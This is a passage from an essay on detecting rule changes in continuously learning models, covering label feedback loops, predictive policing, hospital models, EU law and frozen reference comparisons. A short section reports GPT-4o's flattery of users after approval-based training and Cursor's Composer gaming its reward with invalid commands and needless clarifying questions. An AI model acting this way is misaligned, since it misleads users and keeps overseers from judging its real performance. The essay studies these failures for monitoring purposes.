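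A slightly different change does not show up in either measure. Suppose there are two groups, each with 4 percent of the applicants, and half of each group would repay. The old rule refuses the first group and accepts the second, and the new rule does the opposite. Each group's error rate stays at 50 percent, and across the two groups, wrongful refusals and wrongful acceptances each stay at 2 percent of all applications. To see the change, the bank would have to measure the error by group and class together, for example as the share of good payers in the first group that it refuses.

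| Change in the rule | Overall error | By group | By class | By group and class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a group it used to refuse | same | same | changes | changes |
| Swaps its decisions on two equal groups | same | same | same | changes |
| Refuses different good payers within one group | same | same | same | same |

As the last row shows, the bank can miss a change in its rule however it combines the two measures. Everyone in a cell such as "good payers in the first group" has the same true label, so the cell's error is the share of people who got the wrong decision. If the old rule refuses 10 percent of these good payers and the new rule refuses a different 10 percent, the error stays the same although 20 percent of them get a different decision.

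The bank could divide the cells further, but it would soon have too few cases in each. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million kinds of customer. Even for a single small group, the results are noisy. Among 1,000 labelled applications, the 8 percent group would include about 40 good payers. If the model wrongly refused 10 percent of them, the estimate of that rate would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The bank would also have to guess in advance which groups to watch.

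Minimizing the difference in accuracy between groups does not settle which model to use either. Marx and colleagues compared competing models on one dataset by their difference in accuracy between African Americans and other people, and 102 models were within 1 percent of the best value. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Long and colleagues, which found that imposing fairness requirements on groups can make decisions about individuals more arbitrary. Singh and Castillo suggest that such requirements may have had the opposite effect in their study by ruling out some of the more unusual models, though they did not test this separately. The effect probably depends on the data and on the other requirements the models must meet.

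Finer error measures are least useful when the labels change. Suppose the model wrongly blocked 5 percent of subscription payments before the investigators' new policy. After learning the policy, it wrongly passes 5 percent of them. The error rate for subscription payments is the same in both periods, although the model now blocks nearly every one it would have passed before. Counting blocked subscription payments would reveal the change, but that count measures decisions rather than errors.

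## When the labels move together with the model

The practical argument for trusting the error rate assumes that the training labels are an outside standard, like the width a customer has ordered for a bolt. The objection is that they often are not, because the people who write them may change their minds or look at the model's decision before making their own. A better detector would not settle this disagreement, which is about where the labels come from.

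### Four causes of the same record

Suppose that in one week of April the labels on small petrol-station purchases change from "legitimate" to "fraud". The live model makes a few dozen extra errors, learns to block these purchases, and returns to an error rate of 5 percent. At least four things could have produced those labels:

- The world changed. Thieves have started to test stolen cards at petrol stations.
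- The labellers changed their standard. Investigators used to dismiss disputes over small sums, and now they file them as fraud.
- The model's outputs shaped the labels. The model blocked some of these purchases after a few chance frauds, the investigators took each block as a sign of fraud, and their labels made the model block more.
- Someone supplied misleading data, for example by disputing purchases that were genuine.

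The live model works only with the attributes and labels it receives, so if all four causes deliver the same ones in the same order, it goes through the same updates, makes the same errors and ends with the same rule. A detector that reads the model's confidence or counts its decisions would not help, because those would also be the same. In practice the causes often produce different patterns. Labels that the model has shaped tend to match its predictions from the start, so the error rate may never rise, but a good model on stable data also has a flat error rate.

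The bank has a clear reason to let the model follow the labels only if the labels changed because thieves changed their behavior. If the investigators have changed their standard, the bank must first decide whether it wants the new one. If the model shaped the labels, following them entrenches its mistakes, and if the disputes are false, following them gives the people behind them what they want. Anyone who can feed labels or cases to a learning model has some influence over its rule.

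### Reviewers who see the model's suggestion first

Suppose the bank's reviewers see the model's suggestion before they label a payment. The model gets 200 out of 1,000 payments wrong. The reviewers correct 50 of these mistakes and accept the other 150. The system then compares the model's predictions with the reviewers' labels and finds 50 errors, so it records an error rate of 5 percent when the true rate is 20 percent. The 150 accepted mistakes go into the training data as correct answers.

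If e is the true error and c the share of mistakes that the reviewers correct, then

recorded error = c · e

as long as they never overturn a correct decision. A record of 5 percent could mean a true error of 5 percent with perfect reviewers, 10 percent with reviewers who correct half of the mistakes, or 20 percent with reviewers who correct a quarter. The true error could therefore double while the reviewers became half as careful, and the record would stay flat. This is not far-fetched. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, discuss "automation complacency", in which clinicians rely on a system more than they should because it has been right in the past. The earlier bound on how far two rules with a 5 percent error can differ is no help either, because it assumes one set of labels for both rules.

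Alarms also come more slowly. If only a quarter of the extra mistakes are recorded, a jump of 0.30 in the error rate appears as 0.075. On a frozen model, the earlier CUSUM with a threshold of 25 would then need about 385 cases to raise an alarm, instead of 86.

The reviewers can even keep the model from learning. With correct labels, the earlier leaf with 40 legitimate payments and 10 frauds switched to blocking soon after 90 percent of its payments became fraud. But if the reviewers see the model's decision to pass these payments and correct only a quarter of its mistakes, they label just 22.5 percent of the payments as fraud. Most payments are still labeled legitimate, so the leaf keeps passing every payment. It is wrong on 90 percent of them, but its recorded error has risen only from 20 to 22.5 percent. A leaf that decides by majority cannot recover from such a change while the reviewers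 correct fewer than half of its mistakes.

### Outcomes only for accepted applicants

A lender has to grant a loan to find out whether the applicant repays it. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the model accepts 700, of whom 35 default. The recorded error is 5 percent. Of the 300 it refuses, 150 would have repaid, but the lender never gets labels for them. The true error is 185 in 1,000, or 18.5 percent.

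The model then becomes stricter and refuses another 200 people, of whom 25 would have defaulted and 175 would have repaid. It now accepts 500 people, 10 of whom default, so the recorded error drops to 2 percent, but the true error rises to 33.5 percent. The lender may have good reasons to be strict, since a default usually costs more than a lost customer, but it cannot weigh these costs without counting the good customers it refuses.

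A new model that learns from an old model's decisions has a related problem. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people already act on a risk score and a developer replaces it with a score fitted to the resulting data. The new score is miscalibrated, so its probabilities no longer match how often the outcome occurs. This kind of loop can also occur without a computer. The simulation study *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* examines how doctors learn about a disease from diagnosed cases when some cases are more likely than others to be diagnosed.

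The code editor Cursor provides an example from a product in use. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they trained the model on these reactions by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely if they have earned a high reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

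0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Cursor wanted this result, since unwanted suggestions distract programmers. But users cannot react to a suggestion they never see, so the acceptance rate does not show whether the model has also stopped making some useful ones.

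### Patrols that find crime where they look

Police forces have used software to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then supply much of the data for the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple case of this feedback. One officer patrols two areas, and an urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

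If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols settles at a random value that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the crime rates are 10 and 11 percent, all patrols eventually go to the 11 percent area, because more patrols discover more crimes, which attract more patrols. An officer who spends 90 percent of days in one of two equally criminal areas will find about 90 percent of the discovered crimes there. A forecast that puts 90 percent of discoveries in that area is accurate, although it is wrong about where the crimes happen.

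Ensign and colleagues then simulated areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use from an earlier study by Lum and Isaac. They paired the area with the most recorded incidents with the area that had the second most. By those estimates, the first area should receive 56.7 percent of the patrols, but in 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, its share moved towards 100 percent. Adding crimes reported by residents, with equal weight, greatly reduced the distortion but did not remove it. By the paper's formula, the first area would end up with about 60 percent of patrols, under the generous assumption that residents report crimes at their true rate in every area.

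The proposed remedy is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to the patrols. If officers go to an area 90 percent of the time, the system ignores 90 percent of the crimes they find there. In the simulations, the shares settled near the correct values, and the filter also worked on a version of PredPol, a commercial program. Using the filter requires knowing how likely each patrol was, which can't be worked out from the crime data alone. It also requires at least a few patrols in every area. Similarly, a lender that never accepts a certain kind of applicant has no outcomes to reweight.

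These results come from simulations that assume police discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. They show that a feedback loop of this kind can run away, but they don't measure how far that has happened in any actual police force.

### Hospital models that learn from their own effects

Adam and colleagues studied the problem in intensive care, where the urn model does not apply because the predictions depend on each patient's measurements. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctors believe it and give palliative care instead of treatment. The patient then dies, which makes the wrong prediction correct.

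A simulation of this used 31,269 stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. Whenever the current model raised a false alarm and the doctors followed it, the simulation changed the patient's label from survival to death, and the model was then updated on the changed labels. A random forest retrained every year did much better than one trained only on the earliest data when the labels were correct, but worse when it was retrained on the changed labels.

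In another test, researchers set a logistic regression to raise false alarms for 20 percent of surviving patients. That share kept rising over 50 updates. The AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed stable throughout, even though they computed it on patients whose labels the model had not influenced. A hospital with independent labels can therefore still miss the rise in false alarms if it tracks only the AUC.

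False alarms rose fastest when the model made small updates from only the newest data, which is roughly how a live model learns. They rose more slowly when doctors followed the model only part of the time. Adam and colleagues say that existing drift detectors, such as the one by Harel and colleagues, are of limited use here because the change in the labels agrees with the model's predictions.

They also suggest testing whether the model identifies a larger share of the recorded deaths after deployment than before. With 1,000 training cases and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, this test needed only 60 new cases to detect the loop. But they ran it on shuffled data in which nothing else was changing. On a real ward, a genuine improvement in the model would also raise that share.

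Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) followed up with neural networks of several sizes in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They point out that such a model can get worse while its performance on the recorded labels seems stable or even improves. The larger networks deteriorated faster when false alarms were common, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Keeping all the old training data helped. When the system discarded old data as new data arrived, frequent updates did more harm than rare ones.

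Most of these simulations assume the worst case, in which every false alarm comes true. Labels can also move the other way when doctors act on a correct warning and save the patient, because the record then counts the warning as a false alarm. More useful warnings therefore make the model look worse, and retraining teaches it to give fewer of them.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated this effect for CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and surveyed the clinicians, who disagreed with 34 of the alerts, so the staff were clearly not just following the system. The researchers then simulated retraining with values based on this review. Each round changed the AUC by less than 2 percent, but the changes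 accumulated. Leaving out patients who had an alert but no bad outcome seemed to reduce this accumulation.

Vaid and colleagues found a larger effect in a simulation with 130,000 critical care admissions, described in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Performance fell severely after retraining, even when doctors made little use of the model. One model could also distort another's labels. A model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury changes which patients die, so a mortality model developed later learns from altered outcomes. The size of the effect depends heavily on how often doctors act on a prediction and how often that helps. The Toronto team took those rates from real alerts, so its smaller estimate is probably the better guide for a system like CHARTwatch.

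### Language models that learn from users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The case is relevant because OpenAI used its users' approval both to train the model and to test it. GPT-4o was not strictly a live model, because it did not learn case by case from its conversations. Instead, OpenAI trained and tested each in a series of updates before releasing it.

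OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. The update reached everyone on a Friday, and the company started undoing it that Sunday.

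In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The case does not clearly match any of the four causes. Users probably rated answers sincerely, but a rating measures whether somebody liked an answer, which is only part of what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI had an outside standard, because its written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test applied it.

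*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case closer to continuous learning. Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. (Daily Dose of DS dates the announcement to March 2026.) Each version still learns from a large batch of interactions and is tested before release. In a comparison run with users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

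Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The training system originally discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer issued invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. In both cases the model affected which of its failures counted, much as a strict lending model affects which applicants get a label. Cursor noticed the drop in edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

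Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This practical argument is correct, but Composer's broken commands gained their advantage because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

### When the new standard is legitimate

A defender of the error rate can reply that standards are supposed to change. Adam and colleagues note that definitions of diseases and best practices shift over time, so a hospital often cannot train a model once and keep it. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) consider updates to clinical models necessary despite the new risks. The bank's investigators may have had good reasons to file forgotten subscriptions as fraud, perhaps because some merchants were hiding their terms. A model that kept February's rule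 would then be wrong. Some ChatGPT users may sincerely prefer a warmer tone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and no single default can suit them all.

The reply is right that an old rule has no special authority just because it came first. But whether a new standard is legitimate depends on who adopted it and whether they were entitled to, not on whether the labels contain it. At the bank, the decision would probably belong to the head of the fraud department, together with the lawyers if customers could lose money or access to their accounts. Investigators who quietly start filing cases differently do not have that authority, even if all of them do it. In a hospital, the clinicians responsible for the diagnosis would have to decide. OpenAI concluded that interpreting user feedback was "ultimately our responsibility" and promised to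 approve a model's behavior explicitly before each launch. That may not satisfy users who want a say in how the model treats them.

Whoever decides whether to approve a new standard has to know about it, and a live model applies the standard as soon as it has learned the new labels. Unless the investigators announce their policy in advance, approval can only come after the model has begun to block customers' payments. A dated record of filing policies would help the bank explain April's labels better than any statistic computed from the errors. For changes that nobody announces, the bank would need labels from people who work independently of the model.

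### What EU law asks of systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act addresses models that shape their own data. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Developers must also take appropriate measures against any loops that remain. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, state that such biases tend to increase gradually and that monitoring after release is key to handling the risks of systems that keep learning.

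This rule would cover reviewers who copy the model's suggestions and, arguably, a lender's missing outcomes. It would not cover investigators who change their standard on their own, because no output of the model caused the change. Article 15(4) sets no numerical limit or test. A low error rate on the training labels would be poor evidence of compliance, since a feedback loop can lower that rate.

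The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts fraud detection, so the rule would cover the bank's loan model but not its fraud model. The rule does not apply yet, and an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

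## Comparing the live model with a frozen reference

To detect a change in a live model's rule, the bank needs a reference that does not change with it. The simplest option is a copy of the model itself. For example, the bank can save the fraud model as it stood on 1 March and never train that copy again. This *frozen reference* runs in the background on the same attributes as the live model but decides no payments. The bank can compare its answers with the new labels to check whether March's rule still fits. It can also compare them with the live model's decisions, which requires no labels, to see how far the live model has moved from March's rule.

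### Scoring the reference on new labels

For every labelled payment, the system records a 1 if the reference's prediction differs from the label and a 0 otherwise. It feeds this record to the CUSUM in place of the live model's errors. In the earlier example, where the error rate jumped by 30 points, a frozen model's errors pushed the CUSUM past its threshold of 25 after about 86 payments, whereas the live model recovered before its errors could do so. Smaller jumps also push the sum past the threshold eventually if they exceed the tolerance of 1 point, and a jump of 3 points takes about 1,250 payments. A jump below the tolerance produces no lasting upward trend in the sum.

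The bank has to save both the model and the code that computes its attributes. If somebody later changes how the system converts foreign currencies, the reference will receive different inputs, and its errors may rise even though neither fraud nor the labels have changed.

The normal error rate p₀ should be estimated from payments the copy did not learn from, such as the first few thousand after the freeze. The estimate has to be fairly precise because the copy's errors persist, and so does any mistake in p₀. Suppose the true rate is 5 percent. An estimate from 1,000 payments has a standard error of 0.7 points, so it could be 1.4 points too low. With a tolerance of 1 point, the CUSUM would then gain almost 0.004 per payment and reach 25 after about 6,600 payments, even if nothing had changed. With 4,000 payments, an equally unlucky estimate would be 0.7 points too low, which is within the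 tolerance.

Simulation is the usual way to choose the threshold. The bank can draw many artificial streams from a quiet period, run the CUSUM over each, and pick a level that few of them cross. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a design for monitoring language models that make decisions, sets every alarm level so that at most 5 percent of streams without a shift raise a false alarm. This limit holds only for streams as long as the simulated ones.

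An alarm from the reference means March's rule fits the labels less well than before. Careless labelling would have the same effect, but the bank can largely rule it out by subtracting the live model's error on the same payments. If a random share q of the labels flips, an error rate of e becomes e + q(1 − 2e). With q at 10 percent, two models with an error of 5 percent both rise to 14 percent, so the difference between them stays at zero. If the labels instead follow a new rule that the live model has learned, the reference may have an error of 35 percent and the live model 5 percent.

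*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) applies a similar subtraction to votes in which people compare two language models and can answer "both are bad". The 18 models studied were frozen, but this vote became significantly more common over time for 17 of them, and the average trend across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. The paper attributes the rise to raters' growing standards. Subtracting the monthly changes on pairs of other frozen models reduced the average trend to 0.19 points. If the bank's investigators became stricter, the reference's error could rise in the same way.

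The reference also helps when reviewers copy the live model's suggestions. If the live model moves away from March's rule, the reviewers' labels change with it, and the reference's error rate rises. The bank should not conclude from this rise that March's rule was worse, because the copied labels favour the live model.

### Counting disagreements

The second comparison gives the *disagreement rate*. For n payments it is

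D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

where dᵢ is 1 if the two models decide payment i differently and 0 if they agree.

The running average showed why this works, because its estimate had moved by the full size of the jump when its error was back at zero. If the live model in the fraud example recovers by changing exactly the decisions that have become wrong, the disagreement rate after t payments grows as the excess error shrinks:

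D = 0.30 · (1 − e^(−t/40))

The disagreement between the live model and the frozen reference reaches 19 percent after 40 payments and 29 percent after 136, when the CUSUM on the live model's errors peaks. The disagreement then stays at that level, so the bank can measure it once a week and still find the change.

The calculation uses no labels, so it also covers cases that never get one, such as refused loan applicants. But the live model learns only from labels. If labels stopped coming, its rule would stop changing and the disagreement rate would remain at zero, however much fraud changed. The disagreement rate therefore measures a change in the model's criteria, and the bank still needs labels to detect changes in the world that the model has not yet learned.

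The normal level of disagreement is above zero, because learning from more cases changes some decisions even on stable data. In the experiments by Watson-Daniels and colleagues, small updates without drift changed up to 2.9 percent of decisions. The bank can find its own normal level by replaying stable periods from the past. It freezes a copy of the model at the start of each period and records the copy's disagreement with the live model after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 payments. For each of these counts, it then sets a limit that only one stable period in twenty exceeds. If the normal rate is 3 percent, a sample of 1,000 payments has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so sampling error could explain a reading of 4 percent but probably not one of 6 percent.

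### A forest that never replaces its trees

Minato and colleagues tested a remedy that resembles the first comparison. They replaced the adaptive forest with a "static" forest of Hoeffding trees without internal detectors. On the simulated markets, Page-Hinkley detected 913 of 1,080 changes with this forest and none with the adaptive one. On the boundary streams, it missed no changes with error jumps of 0.25 or more. The static forest also kept most of the adaptive forest's reduction in false alarms relative to a single tree.

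The "static" forest was probably still updating the leaves of its trees, despite its name. After the largest shift it was right in about 74.5 percent of cases, compared with 98.5 percent for the adaptive forest. Half of all cases are positive under the old rule and almost none are under the new one, so a forest that had stopped learning would have been right only about half the time. Continued learning also fits the paper's description, because it mentions only the missing detectors and the fully frozen forest in the replay experiment was a separate model.

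The 913 detections therefore show what happens when a model recovers slowly, and are only indirect evidence about a frozen copy. A cumulative detector should work at least as well on a frozen copy, because the copy's error rate does not fall back after the change. If that error rate jumped by 0.33, a CUSUM with a threshold of 50 would detect the change after about 160 cases. The same CUSUM detected none of 100 changes when applied to the adaptive forest.

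The static forest led to no misses, whereas blocking tree replacement in the replay experiment raised detection to only 49 in 100. The difference in threshold, 50 in the replays and 25 here, accounts for some of the gap. The age of the trees may account for more. The adaptive forest replaces one of its ten trees by chance about once in 170 cases, so an average tree lasts only about 1,700 cases, and young leaves change their decisions quickly. The static forest's trees had accumulated label counts since the stream began.

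A frozen reference does not help every detector. ADWIN found 959 changes with the static forest and 1,063 with the adaptive one, so a bank that already uses ADWIN with well-matched checking intervals could lose detections by switching to a static model.

The loss of about 24 points of accuracy that Minato and colleagues call "inescapable" is so only if the same forest makes the decisions and supplies the alarm with errors. If the adaptive forest makes the decisions and a frozen copy only feeds the alarm, customers never experience the copy's mistakes. This arrangement, which Minato and colleagues did not test, requires the bank to provide some storage and run a second prediction for each payment.

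### Holding back learning until an alarm

Their own untested proposal uses a single model. The forest would store new cases but not learn from them, even in its leaves, until the outside alarm goes off.

In the fraud example, a model that waits to learn until the CUSUM reaches 25 makes about 26 extra errors in the 86 payments before that point. If it then learns from all the stored payments at once, it makes one or two more, for a total of about 27. A model that learns throughout makes 12. Waiting therefore adds about 15 wrong decisions, which may be acceptable in exchange for a reliable alarm.

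Smaller changes cause relatively more extra errors. A jump of 3 points would take 1,250 payments to trigger the alarm and cause nearly 40 extra errors, compared with about one for a model that learns at the same speed as before. A jump below the tolerance might never trigger the alarm, and the model would then keep making those errors indefinitely. The bank could instead release the stored cases on a schedule, but the model would then learn slow changes without any alarm.

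Waiting lets the bank examine the new labels before the live model acts on them, whereas a frozen copy reveals a new rule only after the live model has begun to apply it. A lender that wants to approve every change of standard might accept the delay, but it is harder to justify for card fraud, because thieves would keep using the stolen cards in the meantime.

### Pairs of models that aim for accuracy

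Comparing an older model with a newer one is well established, though usually for a different purpose. *Paired learners for concept drift* (Bach and Maloof, 2008) combined a stable learner, which uses all its experience, with a reactive learner, which uses only a short recent window. The stable learner makes the predictions because it is more accurate while the data are stable. After a change, the reactive learner does better because old cases no longer influence it.

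The method counts the recent cases that the reactive learner got right and the stable one got wrong. *LUNAR* (2020), which applies the same scheme to cellular automata (grids of simple cells that influence their neighbours), signals drift when the share of such cases among the last W exceeds a threshold θ. It then copies the reactive learner's state into the stable one. The comparison directly tests whether retraining helps, a condition Hinder and colleagues called A-model drift.

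Bach and Maloof tested their pairs on two synthetic problems and on data about meeting scheduling, electricity prices and malware. The pairs did at least as well as methods that needed more time and memory. But neither learner is frozen, because the stable one also learns the new labels, only more slowly. After a replacement, the pair no longer contains the old rule, so a bank could not use the pair in December to find out what had changed since March.

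*DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi, Jothimurugesan and colleagues, 2021) uses frozen copies of the model, but only recent ones. It divides the stream into batches and saves the model version with the lowest loss in each of the last two windows of W batches. It tests the better of these two snapshots on every new batch. If the snapshot's loss exceeds its earlier best by more than δ, the system enters a "reactive state" and starts training a second model from scratch. For the next r batches, it predicts with whichever model did better on the previous batch. It then keeps the better of the two models, unless the snapshot's loss recovers sooner and the system leaves the reactive state early.

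In an earlier version, Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues (2020) ran the alarm on the live model. In the 2021 paper, they switched to snapshots, partly because slow drift is easier to detect with a model that has not learned from the latest data.

The 2020 paper compared DriftSurf with MDDM, which resets its model after an alarm, and AUE, an ensemble of ten models. DriftSurf had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 7 of 13 streams. On forest cover, its error was 26.8 percent, compared with 31.3 percent for MDDM, which kept raising alarms and discarding useful models. On electricity prices, a model that made no adjustment for drift was the most accurate. In the 2021 paper, DriftSurf again generally did better than both other methods across ten datasets.

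These results are good for prediction, but a fraud team would want to know when the world has changed. If the old model adapts well enough to the new data, DriftSurf keeps it and treats the alarm as false, even though the change was real. The snapshots are also never more than 2W batches old, so a change that takes much longer than that may never look large.

### Reference policies in language-model training

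When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often keep a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference policy. A policy here is the set of probabilities with which a model gives its possible answers. The copy serves to limit change. Training maximises

reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref the reference, and β the price of moving away from it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures the distance between the two:

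KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

with the sum running over all possible answers y. Suppose the reference flatters the user in 10 percent of its answers to some question and the trained model in 40 percent. The divergence is 0.4 · ln 4 + 0.6 · ln(2/3), or about 0.31. Both models still usually avoid flattery, so a comparison of their most likely kind of answer would find no difference.

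With β at 0.1, the penalty for this shift is 0.031 in reward, so the shift becomes worthwhile once flattering answers earn about 0.1 more than other answers. The penalty therefore restrains any change the reward encourages, whether good or bad. Averaging over many questions can also hide a change. If the shift affects only one question in a hundred, the average divergence is about 0.003. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives a similar warning about summary figures, after finding that one part of a model's measured bias halved while another stayed exactly the same.

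Training recipes differ in whether they penalize a model for moving away from the reference. DAPO, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, drops the penalty because a model that learns to reason is expected to move far from its starting point. Nvidia's ProRL, from the same year, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model, since the penalty would otherwise come to dominate training. Each replacement resets the distance to zero, so a developer who wants to know how far the model has moved in total has to keep the original copy.

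### Copies trained to disagree

In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) built a detector that worked for neural networks but did badly for trees. This result doesn't necessarily count against comparing a forest with a frozen copy, because the detector doesn't use one. It splits each batch of new cases into two parts and makes a copy of the ensemble for each part. The detector labels each case with the ensemble's own prediction, flips these labels, and trains each copy on its part. It then measures how often the members of each copy disagree with one another, and signals drift if a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds a difference between the two copies.

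The ensembles had 100 members, and each stream had five changes. On one SEA stream with abrupt changes, the tree version took an average of 2,025 cases to detect a change, compared with 365 for the neural networks and 249 for the Page-Hinkley test applied to the errors. On a stream with a rotating boundary, the tree version took 1,400 cases and raised 17 false alarms. The neural networks took 685 cases and raised one false alarm, while Page-Hinkley took 152 cases and raised seven.

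Sá Neves and colleagues blame the rigidity of the trees, which learn mostly by adding new branches and so barely respond to a brief period of flipped labels. This seems to conflict with Minato and colleagues' finding that leaf updates removed nearly all the excess errors in their forest. But the two groups used different ensembles and trained the trees to learn different things, so both findings may be right.

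Rigidity in the live forest is much less of a problem when the reference is a frozen copy. By the earlier bound, the disagreement rate is at least as large as the gap between the two models' error rates on the same labels, so if the live forest has recovered from a change and the copy has not, the two must disagree. If the live forest is too rigid to disagree with the copy, it has not recovered either, and its errors provide plenty of evidence for an ordinary alarm.

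### What a rise in disagreement can mean

The bank cannot tell from a disagreement alone which model is right. Sá Neves and colleagues write the error of a new model as the old model's error plus the disagreement between them. The two sides are equal only if the new model is wrong wherever the models differ. In general the sum is an upper limit, because a changed decision may correct a mistake instead of introducing one. To find out which happened, the bank needs trustworthy labels for the payments on which the models differ.

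Learning that the bank wants also raises the disagreement rate. If the bank has approved the new policy on forgotten subscriptions, the live model should disagree with March's rule. The bank can account for this by sorting the disagreements by type. Suppose the models differ on 60 of 1,000 payments, and 50 of these are subscription payments that only the live model blocks. Those 50 match the approved policy, and the other 10 are no more than ordinary learning would produce. This works only if the bank has recorded what it approved and when. If the 50 payments were petrol-station purchases and the bank had no record of approving that change, someone would have to investigate.

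A shift in inputs can raise the disagreement rate even when neither model's rule changes. Suppose the two models differ only on small purchases abroad, which make up 1 percent of payments in spring and 4 percent in the holiday season. The disagreement rate then rises from 1 to 4 percent. To separate this effect from a change in the live model's rule, the bank can also run both models on a fixed set of stored payments, where only a rule change can alter the result. But the stored set contains no payments of a kind that appeared later. If the bank had no Portuguese payments in March, the stored set can't show how the live model treats them, so the bank needs current payments as well.

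| What happened | Reference's error on new labels | Disagreement on current payments | Disagreement on stored payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels changed and the live model learned the new rule | rises | rises | rises, if the set has such cases |
| The labels became noisier at random | rises | changes little | changes little |
| More payments arrive of a kind on which the rules already differed | may rise or fall | rises | same |
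| The world changed and the live model has not learned it yet | rises | same | same |

Monitoring the inputs can help to recognise the case in the third row. *SHIFT-JEV* compares each new input with its nearest neighbours in a stored pool. But such monitors can raise many false alarms. In the comparison by Sá Neves and colleagues, one that used only the inputs raised 154 on a stream where ADWIN raised 7.

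### How long to keep a reference

A reference becomes less useful with age. After two years, its disagreements with the live model reflect many old changes, most of which the bank already knows about. Its error rate also becomes a poor basis for an alarm. Detecting a further rise of the same size takes nearly five times as many cases at an error rate of 35 percent as at 5 percent, because random variation is larger. A second change might also lower the reference's error, for example if the labels on petrol-station purchases went back to what they were in March.

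Frequently replacing the reference creates the opposite problem. Suppose the live model's rule moves steadily in one direction, so that 1 percent of decisions change each month, and the alarm limit is 3 percent. A bank that replaces its reference every month measures 1 percent disagreement each time and never gets an alarm. With a fixed reference, the disagreement rate passes 3 percent in the fourth month and reaches 12 percent after a year.

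A dated series of copies avoids this choice. The bank keeps a copy of the model from every month and runs all of them on the same payments. If the rule changed suddenly in June, December's model disagrees strongly with every copy up to May and only slightly with the later ones. If the rule has been moving steadily, the disagreement grows with the age of the copy. The bank can also compare the sum of the monthly changes with the disagreement between the first and last copies. If the model changes its decision on 1 percent of payments in each of twelve months, and the first and last copies disagree on 12 percent, the rule has moved in one direction. If they disagree on only 2 percent, the model has mostly gone back and forth on the same borderline payments.

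A series of copies also means more comparisons, and so more false alarms. If twelve independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 percent. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring copies are similar. The bank should still set the limits for the whole series together, again by replaying quiet periods.

All of this assumes that a stored copy still behaves as it did when the bank saved it. The bank can easily ensure this for a decision tree on its own computers, but it is harder for a language model that another company runs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* describes a Claude 4.6 model that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. In June, the model used extended thinking in 59 percent of repeated runs. It used extended thinking in every run under the settings with which the study later tried to recover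 its earlier behavior. The paper recommends recording the model's name, the date of every measurement and some examples of the model's behavior.

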